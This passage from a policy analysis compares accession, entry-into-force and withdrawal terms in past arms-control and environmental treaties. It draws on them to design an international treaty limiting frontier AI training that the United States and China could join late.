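A narrower rule is more credible. The parties could let any company that met the treaty's standards sell AI services in their markets, wherever it was based. This would copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply. A case in Italy illustrates on a small scale how this might work. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company suspended ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with new privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training,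 without the United States having to join any agreement.

Such a rule works best for what a regulator can test in the finished product, such as whether a model helps users make weapons. It works less well for a training licence. A regulator in Tokyo cannot tell from a model's answers whether the developer had permission to train it, just as it is hard to tell from a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs. The developer would have to open its records. Border controls do little against Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, although the parties could still stop hospitals and banks from using them.

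**Chips and chipmaking equipment** are, in theory, the middle powers' strongest source of leverage. As the MIRI team describes, American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips' finest features, and two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory the chips need are South Korean. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea together cut off supply, production of the most advanced chips would stop.

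Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are very unlikely to act together against the United States. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. Taiwan also could not easily join the treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced chipmaking machines in California, where American export controls apply directly. Washington could also respond by withholding Nvidia's chips, which treaty members use in their data centres.

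The threat is credible against China, but most of it has already been carried out. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines there, largely because the United States objected. Offering to lift such restrictions if China joined would be a large reward, but the United States would try to stop the members from doing so. China is also working to replace each step of the supply chain. The MIRI team thinks progress is slow, but any leverage the members have will shrink as China succeeds.

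An offer of shared computing power would give the United States and China little reason to join, because the middle powers have little to share. An American company would gain nothing useful from time on Canadian or European machines. China might gain something, but its government would be very unlikely to accept supervision of its developers in return for a small increase in capacity.

The offer makes more sense for countries with few chips. Kenya or Indonesia might join for computing time and help setting up a regulator, much as developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol for its fund. The offer might also help win over India, whose population could decide whether a treaty with a population threshold takes effect.

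**A say in technical standards.** The parties can reserve votes for members in the treaty's own body, which would decide how to test a model before it goes on sale. They cannot keep American and Chinese engineers out of the existing international standards bodies, where both countries already have seats. Members lose nothing by withholding a vote in the treaty body, so the threat is believable. But a superpower will care about it only if the tests affect its companies' sales, as the chemical inspections would have affected American exporters. China may care more than the United States, because the organisation it is setting up in Shanghai has common technical standards among its functions.

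The MIRI team also proposes that members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, staff or teach prohibited research anywhere in the world. This would affect the American industry, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several American developers have research offices in Europe, Canada and Japan. But the team warns that a few researchers who move can take a good deal of expertise with them. Under its plan, they would have to go to a country short of chips, whereas if the treaty covered only middle powers, they could move to California, where there are more chips and higher salaries.

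### Trade law, retaliation and pressure on single members

*Trade law.* Members of the World Trade Organization must generally treat one another's goods alike, and they have made similar promises about many services. A ban on AI services from countries outside the treaty looks like the kind of discrimination these rules forbid. But the rules allow exceptions for measures that protect life, health or national security. No government has ever brought a formal complaint against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

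A WTO dispute over shrimp shows the legal limits on import bans. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, because it required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that allowed programmes offering comparable protection. An AI treaty would be safest from a similar challenge if its members assessed each company's product, recognised equivalent safeguards and held domestic developers to the same standard.

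The WTO's appeals body has not worked since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can usually block the result by appealing. The European Union, Canada, Japan and China have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, so China could obtain a final ruling against those members. The United States is not part of the arrangement and could not obtain such a ruling, so it would be more likely to impose tariffs than to sue.

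Retaliation is the more serious danger. The United States can raise tariffs or restrict chips and cloud services, and China can restrict the rare earths used in motors and electronics. Legal drafting cannot prevent this, but members can reduce the risk by choosing rules that foreign companies can satisfy at a reasonable price, since some of those companies may then prefer compliance to a trade war. Members can also give long notice before restrictions begin. The Montreal Protocol allowed more than two years before its first import ban, and the Kigali Amendment delayed its trade restrictions until 2033 and gave them a separate ratification threshold.

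*Pressure on single members* has often worked. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That autumn the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within weeks.

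In both cases one government had acted alone. A treaty can require its members to apply a rule on the same day and to compensate any member singled out for retaliation. Since December 2023, a European Union law has allowed joint countermeasures when another country tries to coerce a member state. In September 2025 the EU fined Google nearly €3 billion despite American threats, though fining one company is milder than closing a market. Japan and South Korea belong to no such bloc, and a compensation fund could not replace an American security guarantee. Some middle-power proposals include penalties on outsiders that grow over time, which would give a superpower good reason to press the weakest member early.

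### Which side needs the trade more

Non-party rules have worked when outsiders needed the members' trade more than the members needed theirs. South Korea could not easily replace the members' markets for its cars and electronics, while the members could buy both elsewhere. An American chemical company might have lost a French customer to a German supplier, with little effect on the customer. In both treaties, each new member also enlarged the market closed to non-members, which made the tipping described in economists' models more likely.

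Joining earlier treaties also required fairly little of states. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them, and the United States was already burning its chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. If American and Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide which country is stronger, a limit on frontier training would hurt them far more than losing sales in Europe, Japan and Canada, and neither country would accept one to keep selling there. The middle powers could realistically require safety tests, incident reports and access for inspectors as a condition of selling in their markets, because these cost a developer little compared with the revenue at stake.

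Even for those duties, the members at present need American models more than any single American company needs Canada. The members would have more leverage if the rule applied to each company separately. Hospitals in Toronto can do without some developers' models as long as they have a capable one. If one leading American company accepted the tests, the hospitals could switch to its model, and Canada could shut out the other companies without leaving the hospitals short.

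## Terms on which a major power can join late

Even a superpower that wanted access to the members' markets would have to join a treaty that other states had written. How much it must accept depends on the accession clause and a few related articles. These determine who may join, whether a newcomer can exempt itself from some duties, how long it has to comply, how much say it gets, who can amend the treaty and how quickly a member can leave. The table compares three treaties that at least one major power at first refused to join.

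| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Law of the Sea seabed rules since 1994 | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state | Any state | Any state |
| Reservations | Not mentioned | Barred | Barred |
| Time to comply | About 18 months to agree inspections, for states without nuclear weapons | No general transition | Up to 10 years to destroy nuclear weapons, or 15 with an extension |
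| Position of major powers | Five recognised nuclear-weapon states | Council seat reserved for the largest economy | Same as every other party |
| Amendments need | A majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states | Consensus in a council of 36 | Two-thirds of the parties |
| Notice to leave | 3 months | 12 months | 12 months |

### Entry, reservations and votes

All three treaties are open to any state, so the members can neither reject an applicant nor demand concessions in return for entry. Applicants to the World Trade Organization, by contrast, must negotiate their terms with the existing members. China applied to the organisation's predecessor in 1986 and did not become a member until December 2001. It also had to accept stricter rules than other members, including a procedure that for twelve years let them restrict sudden increases in imports from China.

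China accepted those terms because it wanted access to the members' markets. Open accession suits the middle powers better for the Geneva treaty, because they could not demand much from the United States or China in return for letting them join, and a vote on admission would let one hostile member keep a superpower out.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may use a reservation to exempt itself from part of a treaty, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat its purpose. Other parties can then claim the same exemption in their dealings with that state. This discourages reservations to duties that states owe each other, such as sharing incident reports, but not to licensing requirements. If China joined but exempted its military laboratories, Canada would gain nothing from a matching right to leave its own laboratories unlicensed. The drafters could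 therefore bar reservations to the licensing requirements and allow a few specified ones to other provisions.

A government can record its disagreement with a treaty without making a reservation. China's former ambassador Sha Zukang recalled in an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016) that China issued a statement of its objections when it joined the NPT. China still accepted the same duties as the other nuclear-weapon states.

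A treaty can also admit a state before giving it a vote. Any UN member can join the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but a newcomer takes part in decisions only once it has done substantial research on the continent. China joined in 1983 and gained its vote in 1985, the year it opened its first Antarctic station. An AI treaty could withhold a new member's vote until that member had filed its first reports and admitted its first inspectors, so that a superpower could not join simply to weaken the rules from inside.

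### The NPT's date of 1 January 1967

China and France stayed out of the NPT for more than twenty years, although either could have joined at any time and kept its weapons. Article IX, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France first tested in 1960 and China in 1964. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cutoff, so no government could rush a test to qualify.

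France and China had both objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on principle. In June 1968 France told the UN that it would behave like a party but would not join, because the treaty discriminated against countries without the bomb and confirmed the nuclear powers' monopoly. In the 1970s China considered the treaty a conspiracy by the United States and the Soviet Union, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019) by the state broadcaster CGTN.

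President Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That August, China's premier, Li Peng, told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had decided "in principle" to join too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. China acceded on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August. If France had joined alone, China would have been the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. The timing suggests that this influenced China's decision, but doesn't prove it.

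France and China gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty set no limit on the size of France's arsenal, and a 1992 report by the French Senate called accession an essentially political gesture that required no change in France's domestic rules. France did tighten its export policy at about the same time, agreeing to sell sensitive nuclear goods only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

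China and France also each gained a veto over any amendment to the NPT, including a change to the date. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member of the IAEA's board.

A state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 must give up its whole arsenal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel still have not joined.

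The Geneva negotiators could use the same device by recognising as "frontier states" those whose companies had trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power before 1 January 2026. The United States and China could then join without giving up their existing models. A future date would be a mistake, because it would give other countries a reason to rush to train such a model before the deadline.

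An AI lead can grow quickly, so if frontier status brought only privileges, the treaty would legitimise the race it was meant to restrain. States with that status should accept extra duties, such as inspections of large data centres, in return for keeping their models. India would probably still object to a permanent upper class of countries, as it does to the NPT. The drafters could partly meet that objection by making the status expire after ten years unless the parties renewed it.

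### The seabed rules that negotiators rewrote in 1994

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, under an International Seabed Authority. Part XI required mining companies to share their technology and limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. President Reagan refused to sign because of these rules. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and most of the industrialised countries that signed put off ratification. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all from developing countries. It was due to enter into force a year later without most of the states that could pay for the Authority or mine the seabed.

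The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks in 1990 to prevent this. The United Nations lists nine problems that the participants identified, among them costs, voting and the transfer of technology. The talks produced a new agreement, which the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The text, in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), removed most of what the industrialised states disliked:

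| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Mining companies had to transfer technology | Developing states seek it on commercial terms |
| The Authority limited production | No production limits |
| Parties had to fund the first mine of the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company | No duty to fund it, and it must start with joint ventures |
| A review conference could impose changes on every party if three-quarters ratified them | No review conference of this kind |
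| The Council decided most matters by large majorities | Small groups of states can block decisions |

The voting rules gave outsiders protection without giving each of them a veto over everything. The Council has 36 members, divided into groups. One group contains four large consumers or importers of the metals, and another contains four of the largest investors in seabed mining. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision normally needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any group opposes it. Three of the four large consumers or importers can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members want.

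One of those four seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, when the convention entered into force. That state was the United States, and because the date is fixed, it would keep its claim to the seat even if China's economy became larger. From that seat it could block mining regulations, as any of the Council's 36 members can, because the Council can adopt them only by consensus.

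The 1994 agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict, so the negotiators did not have to persuade every existing party to ratify an amendment. A state that joins the convention now accepts both. States that had already ratified the convention could sign the agreement under a simplified procedure, which bound them after a year unless they objected in writing. The agreement needed consent from 40 states, including at least seven from a list of states with early interests in seabed mining, and at least five of those seven had to be developed. Developing countries had some protection too, because provisional application would have ended if the seven had not joined by November 1998.

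The rewrite brought in nearly all the states it was meant for. Germany and Australia joined the convention in October 1994, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The United Nations' status record, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, lists 151 parties.

The United States has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. On 29 July 1994 it signed the agreement that revised the convention's seabed mining rules, and President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October. It was a provisional member of the International Seabed Authority until 1998, when the time limit for that status ran out. The Senate has never voted on the convention. In 2012, 34 senators announced their opposition, exactly enough to defeat it.

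Supporters say that the 1994 Agreement dealt with each American objection to UNCLOS. Opponents reply that American companies would still need other governments' approval to mine (UNCLOS Debate, *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS*). No further concession could have satisfied these opponents without abolishing the International Seabed Authority's main function, which is to control mining. Some American objections to a global AI regulator may also be impossible to meet without abolishing the regulator's main function, and negotiators should find out which ones before they offer anything.

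The United States is now preparing to license mining on its own. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied to mine in international waters under an American law and expects a decision from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The areas that companies have claimed under American law are already comparable in size to those the Authority has licensed (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). The legal scholar Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess the environmental effects before mining. Even if that is right, the developing countries gave up technology, money and votes, and the United States is building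 a rival system.

### Two routes into the nuclear weapons ban

The states that wrote the nuclear weapons ban made no such concessions, but Article 4 gives nuclear-armed states two ways to join. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* calls them "destroy and join" and "join and destroy".

A state that destroys its nuclear weapons before it joins must let an international authority verify that it has permanently ended its weapons programme. A state that joins first must take its weapons out of operation immediately, submit a plan within 60 days and destroy them all by a deadline. Either way, it must also accept IAEA inspections to show that it is not diverting nuclear material back to weapons.

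The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons left the parties' first meeting to set the deadline for a nuclear-armed state that joins to destroy its weapons. The United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022) records that they allowed at most ten years, which can be extended once by up to five years for unexpected difficulties. A country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons has 90 days to have them removed.

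If Britain ratified the treaty on 1 January 2027, it would be bound from 1 April and would have to stand down its submarines' missiles that day. Its plan for destroying its nuclear weapons would be due by 31 May. It would then negotiate the plan with an authority that the parties have not yet chosen, which would submit the result to a meeting of states without nuclear weapons for approval. Britain would have to destroy the weapons by about 2037, or 2042 with the full extension.

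None of the nine nuclear-armed states has used either route, mainly because none wants to disarm, and no deadline could change that. But Article 4 would also be difficult for a government that did want to disarm together with its rivals. A state that joins with weapons must take them out of operation immediately, whatever other states do. Because the treaty bars reservations, Britain could not join on condition that Russia also joined.

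In April 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated that China favours the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, while describing them as a means of strategic deterrence. It also wanted disarmament to proceed step by step, with "undiminished security for all". A state cannot join alone under Article 4 and keep to that principle, so it can cite the principle as a reason to stay out, whether sincerely or as an excuse.

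For an AI treaty, "join and comply" could be much less demanding. A superpower might have to register its existing models within 60 days, license new training runs after a year and open its largest data centres to inspectors after two years. It would not have to delete anything, which removes the worst feature of Article 4 for a newcomer. But any serious limit on frontier training would still leave the first state to accept it exposed to its rival.

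### How Ukraine and Russia moved on the same day

START I had to take in new parties after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, agreeing to cut their long-range nuclear forces by 30 to 40 percent over seven years. By the end of that year, the Soviet weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four countries became parties to START I through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

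START I was not yet in force, because all five states first had to exchange their instruments of ratification. According to a Federation of American Scientists chronology (1995), Russia's parliament approved the treaty on 4 November 1992 on condition that Russia would not exchange instruments until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT. Belarus joined in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, which left Ukraine, with about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory.

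Ukraine wanted security guarantees and compensation before it gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory. Its parliament first ratified START I in November 1993, with conditions that the other parties would not accept. It dropped those conditions in February 1994, after Russia had promised fuel for Ukrainian reactors and the United States had promised money. In the autumn of 1994 the parliament approved joining the NPT, but it required Russia, Britain and the United States to sign a security accord first, as WISE's *NPT and East Europe* (1994) reported.

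Each government was now waiting for another to act, so they acted together. At a ceremony in Budapest on 5 December 1994, the three powers signed the security assurances, Ukraine joined the NPT, and the five states brought START I into force by exchanging their instruments of ratification.

The delay lasted more than three years, but Sokov, an arms control specialist, notes that the governments exchanged data on their weapons and began some inspections soon after the signing. All of them also started taking weapons out of service before they had to.

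The precedent is not a close match for either AI superpower, because Ukraine was much weaker than Russia and was also under heavy pressure from Washington. The arrangement also covered only how the commitments would begin. Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia in 1996 and could not get them back when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 or invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A linked clause for AI therefore has to cover what happens if one side later breaks its promise or leaves.

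### A clause that binds both superpowers or neither

The Geneva treaty could apply its ordinary duties to each superpower as soon as it joined, and link only the limits on frontier training. The clause might read:

> The limits on frontier training bind the United States and China from the same day, 30 days after both have consented to them. If either withdraws, the limits cease to bind the other on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

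Suppose, for example, that each superpower gets a payoff of 1 if both race and 3 if both accept limits. If only one accepts limits, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

| A superpower's choice | Its rival stays out | Its rival joins |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out, ordinary clause | 1 | 4 |
| Join, ordinary clause | 0 | 3 |
| Stay out, linked clause | 1 | 1 |
| Join, linked clause | 1 | 3 |

Under an ordinary clause, each state does better by staying out, whatever its rival does, so both stay out and each gets a payoff of 1. The linked clause binds neither state until both have joined, so a state can no longer benefit from its rival's restraint by staying out. Joining is therefore never worse than staying out and may be much better.

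The ordinary duties of reporting and inspection add a small burden. If they lower a state's payoff by 0.1, a state that joins alone gets 0.9. It would still do better by joining if it thought there was more than a 5 percent chance that its rival would follow.

The clause won't persuade a government that expects a payoff above 3 from racing because it thinks it will win and that winning will be safe. It also leaves an incentive to cheat. Once the limits apply to both states, one that secretly trained a larger model could still get a payoff of 4, so the limits need inspections that would catch it in time. A finding of serious cheating should suspend the other side's limits, just as a withdrawal would.

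The clause also doesn't remove the bargaining advantage of going second. Chinese officials feared that ratifying the test ban before the United States would lose them leverage, and they might feel the same about a conditional promise on AI. The two governments could avoid this by depositing their consent at a joint ceremony, as in Budapest. The drafters could also let one government's consent lapse if the other hasn't consented within three years, so that neither could use the other's old promise as a starting point for new demands.

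A more principled objection is that the link lets each superpower keep its rival from being bound. If China were willing to limit its training even if the United States did not, a treaty that released China from that commitment would leave everyone else worse off. Tlatelolco's solution, which lets a state waive such conditions for itself, would work here too. The Geneva parties would lose little by offering this, though neither superpower seems likely to use it.

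Too many links can also keep a treaty from taking effect. START II, a follow-up treaty with deeper cuts, counted the deadline for its first round of cuts from the day START I entered into force, so the delay over Ukraine pushed that deadline back. Russia then tied START II to the survival of a treaty limiting missile defences. When the United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which never entered into force. An AI treaty should make each superpower's training limits depend only on the other's. If the limits also depended on tariffs, chip exports or Taiwan, a dispute over any of them could stop the limits from taking effect.

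### How much of the text to leave open

Changing a treaty to meet a superpower's demands may weaken the rules for states that have already joined, but refusing to change it may keep the superpower out. The seabed negotiators reopened their text, which brought in most industrialised countries. The parties to the nuclear ban have not reopened theirs, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Much of this difference comes from what each treaty requires. Selling mining technology on commercial terms is a modest change, but no redrafting of Article 4 of the nuclear ban would make a government give up weapons it wants to keep.

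The NPT suggests a third approach, which is to include terms acceptable to the absent powers from the start. China and France needed no concessions in 1992 because the treaty's 1967 cutoff date already counted them as nuclear-weapon states. This approach spares the members a renegotiation, but the drafters must guess what a government will accept decades later. In 1968, for example, nobody could have known whether the cutoff would attract China.

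Reopening the text causes problems beyond the loss of rules. Industrialised states that refused the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 got better terms by waiting twelve years. If the United States and China expect similar concessions from the Geneva parties, each has a reason to stay out longer, and so does any middle power that has not yet ratified. Companies that have already paid for licences and inspections would also complain if their government relaxed the rules for an American competitor that had paid nothing.

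The members could reduce these drawbacks by making a concession take effect only when the state that asked for it joins. For example, if the United States wanted its own safety institute to carry out inspections on American soil, with foreign inspectors observing, the members could adopt a protocol allowing this. The protocol would start on the day the United States joined, so the members would have given up nothing if the Senate rejected the treaty. It would lapse if the United States had not joined within four years.

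The seabed parties could have done this with the reserved seat, which benefits only the United States and has been on offer for more than thirty years. Doing it with the whole 1994 package would have been difficult, because Germany and Japan wanted the same changes and would have had to wait for the US Senate.

Some parts of an AI treaty can also stay open to revision from the beginning without much harm. Computing thresholds, testing methods and reporting forms will need regular updates anyway, and a late member could help revise them. The duty to report serious incidents, the right of inspectors to visit and equal treatment of domestic and foreign companies should be harder to change. If a superpower could bargain these away, the treaty would do little for its existing members.

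A newcomer will also ask what the other parties could later impose on it by majority vote. Under the TPNW, two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, but it binds only those that ratify it. That protects a minority but is too slow for technical limits that the parties revise every year. The seabed Council's voting groups offer a compromise. If the United States and China formed a group of two, they could block a new training limit only together, because a majority of the group would mean both of them. By contrast, each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a change to the NPT alone. China might accept the two-member group more readily than the United States, which would be giving up more by agreeing to be outvoted.

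### Joining and then withdrawing

A superpower that joins late may later withdraw. North Korea is the usual example. It joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had an inspection agreement in force within about eighteen months, but took more than six years. On 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded access to two suspect sites, it gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect.

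In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty requires a departing state to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but no one has the power to reject the explanation.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the computer scientist Finke (2026) proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that limits training. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have joined, and an outsider suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. Members would need to be able to leave before the outsider overtook them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28 percent had a shorter notice period.

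A four-month notice period for withdrawal protects members from an outsider, but much less from a member that leaves. The United States already has its data centres, so it could prepare a training run during the four months and start it the day the notice expired. The linked clause would release China on the same day, but Canada and Japan would have had only four months to adjust. A year's notice, as in the nuclear ban treaty, would be safer for them but less attractive to the superpowers. The treaty could require four months' notice for the limits on frontier training and a year for everything else.

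The treaty could also require a minimum stay. A party to the Paris Agreement cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until November 2020. It rejoined in February 2021, and by the time Trump returned to office in 2025 the three years had passed, so the second withdrawal took only a year. A minimum stay delays withdrawal, and may do so until the government that wants to leave is out of office, but it can also discourage cautious governments from joining.

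The worst outcome for the members would be to soften their rules for a superpower, lose it a few years later and be left with the softer rules. A milder version of this happened under the Kyoto Protocol, when Canada shared in the forest credits agreed at Marrakesh, ratified in 2002 and left ten years later. Any protocol the Geneva parties adopt for one state should therefore end when that state leaves.

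The terms also need to limit what a member can take with it if it leaves. If the parties share the questions they use to test models for dangerous abilities, a government that withdraws could pass them to its developers, who could train models to do well on those tests without making them any safer. New members could receive test results from the first day but the questions only after two years of compliance. The rule should apply to Kenya as well as the United States, since a superpower would probably object to a probation period that applied only to it.

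## What existing AI conventions and drafts provide

Governments have negotiated two main treaties on AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024, and the Shanghai agreement of July 2026 sets up an organisation for sharing know-how. Neither limits the training of frontier models. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would, but no government has adopted one.

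The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that deals mainly with human rights. Parties to its AI convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and a party need not apply it to national security. It would therefore apply to most frontier models only after their training.

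The earliest of the stricter drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would have its parties ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the same limit for new training runs, in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on the United States and China to lead.

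*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that would start without the United States or China and use trade penalties to induce them to join.

| Text | Condition for entry into force | Who may join | Special seats | Rules for outsiders | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | 5 ratifications, 3 of them from member states | Members, the EU and states that negotiated it; others by invitation | None | No penalties | 3 months' notice |
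| Miotti and Wasil | 2 ratifications | Any state | None | None | 6 months' notice |
| MIRI, website version | Not set | Not set | 5 of 15 council seats, for the UN Security Council's permanent members | No AI chips or chipmaking machines, as a rule; sanctions possible | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
| MIRI, Scher and colleagues | Not set | Not set | A council made up at first of the United States and China | Export controls and sanctions | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
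| Middle-power proposal | 20% of world output and 20% of world population | Middle powers first, superpowers later | None in its summary | Trade restrictions, then growing penalties | Heavy penalties suggested |

### Conditions for entry into force

Article 30 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires consent from "five signatories, including at least three member States of the Council of Europe". The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified it by then. By comparison, the nuclear weapons ban needed 50 ratifications and got them in just over three years.

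The EU ratified in May, during a meeting of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău. Its ratification counts toward the five required, but the EU is not a member state of the Council. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Ratification by Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay alone would not bring it into force.

The way the EU joined has made the condition harder to meet. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed. They appear to be leaving this to the EU, which planned to implement the convention "exclusively" through its AI Act and other EU law, according to a draft decision on EU Monitor. So in practice the three required member states must come from the 19 outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

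Opposition to the content probably doesn't explain the delay. The European Commission considered the convention fully compatible with the AI Act when it proposed signing, and the EU still took twenty months to ratify. Other governments may have more domestic work to do, because each party must give people a way to complain about AI systems and have an independent body oversee compliance. Four of the 15 member states signed only after the beginning of December 2025. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much EU law through the European Economic Area, may want to introduce the AI Act first.

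Governments also lose very little by waiting. Norway faces no deadline like the one the Chemical Weapons Convention set for the US Senate, so it can ratify the AI convention in 2028 instead of 2027 without any obvious disadvantage.

The delay is not unusual for this kind of treaty. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention also required five ratifications, including three from member states, and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. If four suitable governments ratified the AI convention before the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, after a delay of almost exactly the same length. A low threshold makes a veto unlikely, but it gives no government a reason to hurry. The Shanghai agreement could well enter into force first, since it needs only three ratifications and already has China's approval.

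Miotti and Wasil set an even lower threshold. Their treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. This would suit the United States and China, which could bring it into force by themselves, but so could Kenya and Uruguay. Whichever two states ratified first would then have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit.

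That wording covers existing models as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Kenya and Uruguay would have to stop their hospitals and companies from using most of the leading models while the rest of the world carried on. No pair of small states has a reason to do this, so the low number would be of little practical use. MIRI's drafts avoid the problem by limiting new training and further training of old models, while letting people keep using existing models.

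Neither MIRI version sets a condition for entry into force, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule every negotiating state would have a veto. Both versions count deadlines from entry into force. Parties then have 120 days to move their large groups of AI chips into declared facilities, and the first review conference meets after three years. The If Anyone Builds It draft states that its writers are not experts in international law and expect governments to negotiate the details. The missing condition matters less if Washington and Beijing both want the agreement, as the writers assume. Middle powers that wanted to begin without those two governments would have to write the condition themselves.

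The middle-power proposal has a weighted condition under which members would not have to impose penalties until their coalition accounted for 20 percent of output and population. The proposal explains that a coalition that large could put real pressure on a superpower, and that middle powers could assemble it without including one. Until then, each government could show the others that it was willing to take part without immediately antagonising Washington or Beijing, or paying for sanctions that were too weak to work.

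This gives early members only limited protection, because a superpower could punish them for ratifying even before they had to punish it. The United States lobbied against the nuclear weapons ban before it took effect. Under the 20 percent rule, it would know better which countries to pressure, because India's decision alone could determine whether a wealthy coalition met the population requirement.

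### Who may join and who decides

Any state could join the Miotti–Wasil treaty by depositing its consent with the UN Secretary-General, and would be bound 30 days later. Existing parties could not refuse a state that wanted to join or bargain over the terms.

The European convention is much less open. Besides the Council of Europe's member states and the EU, only the states that helped negotiate it may sign and ratify it. Irish Tech News lists eleven of these, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and Mexico, but not China. Under Article 31, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite any other state to accede, but only once the convention is in force and with the parties' "unanimous consent".

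MIRI's drafts have no accession clause. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, a state could therefore accede only if the negotiating states had otherwise agreed to allow it or all the parties agreed later. One hostile party might then keep a newcomer out, even though the agreement aims to cover the whole world.

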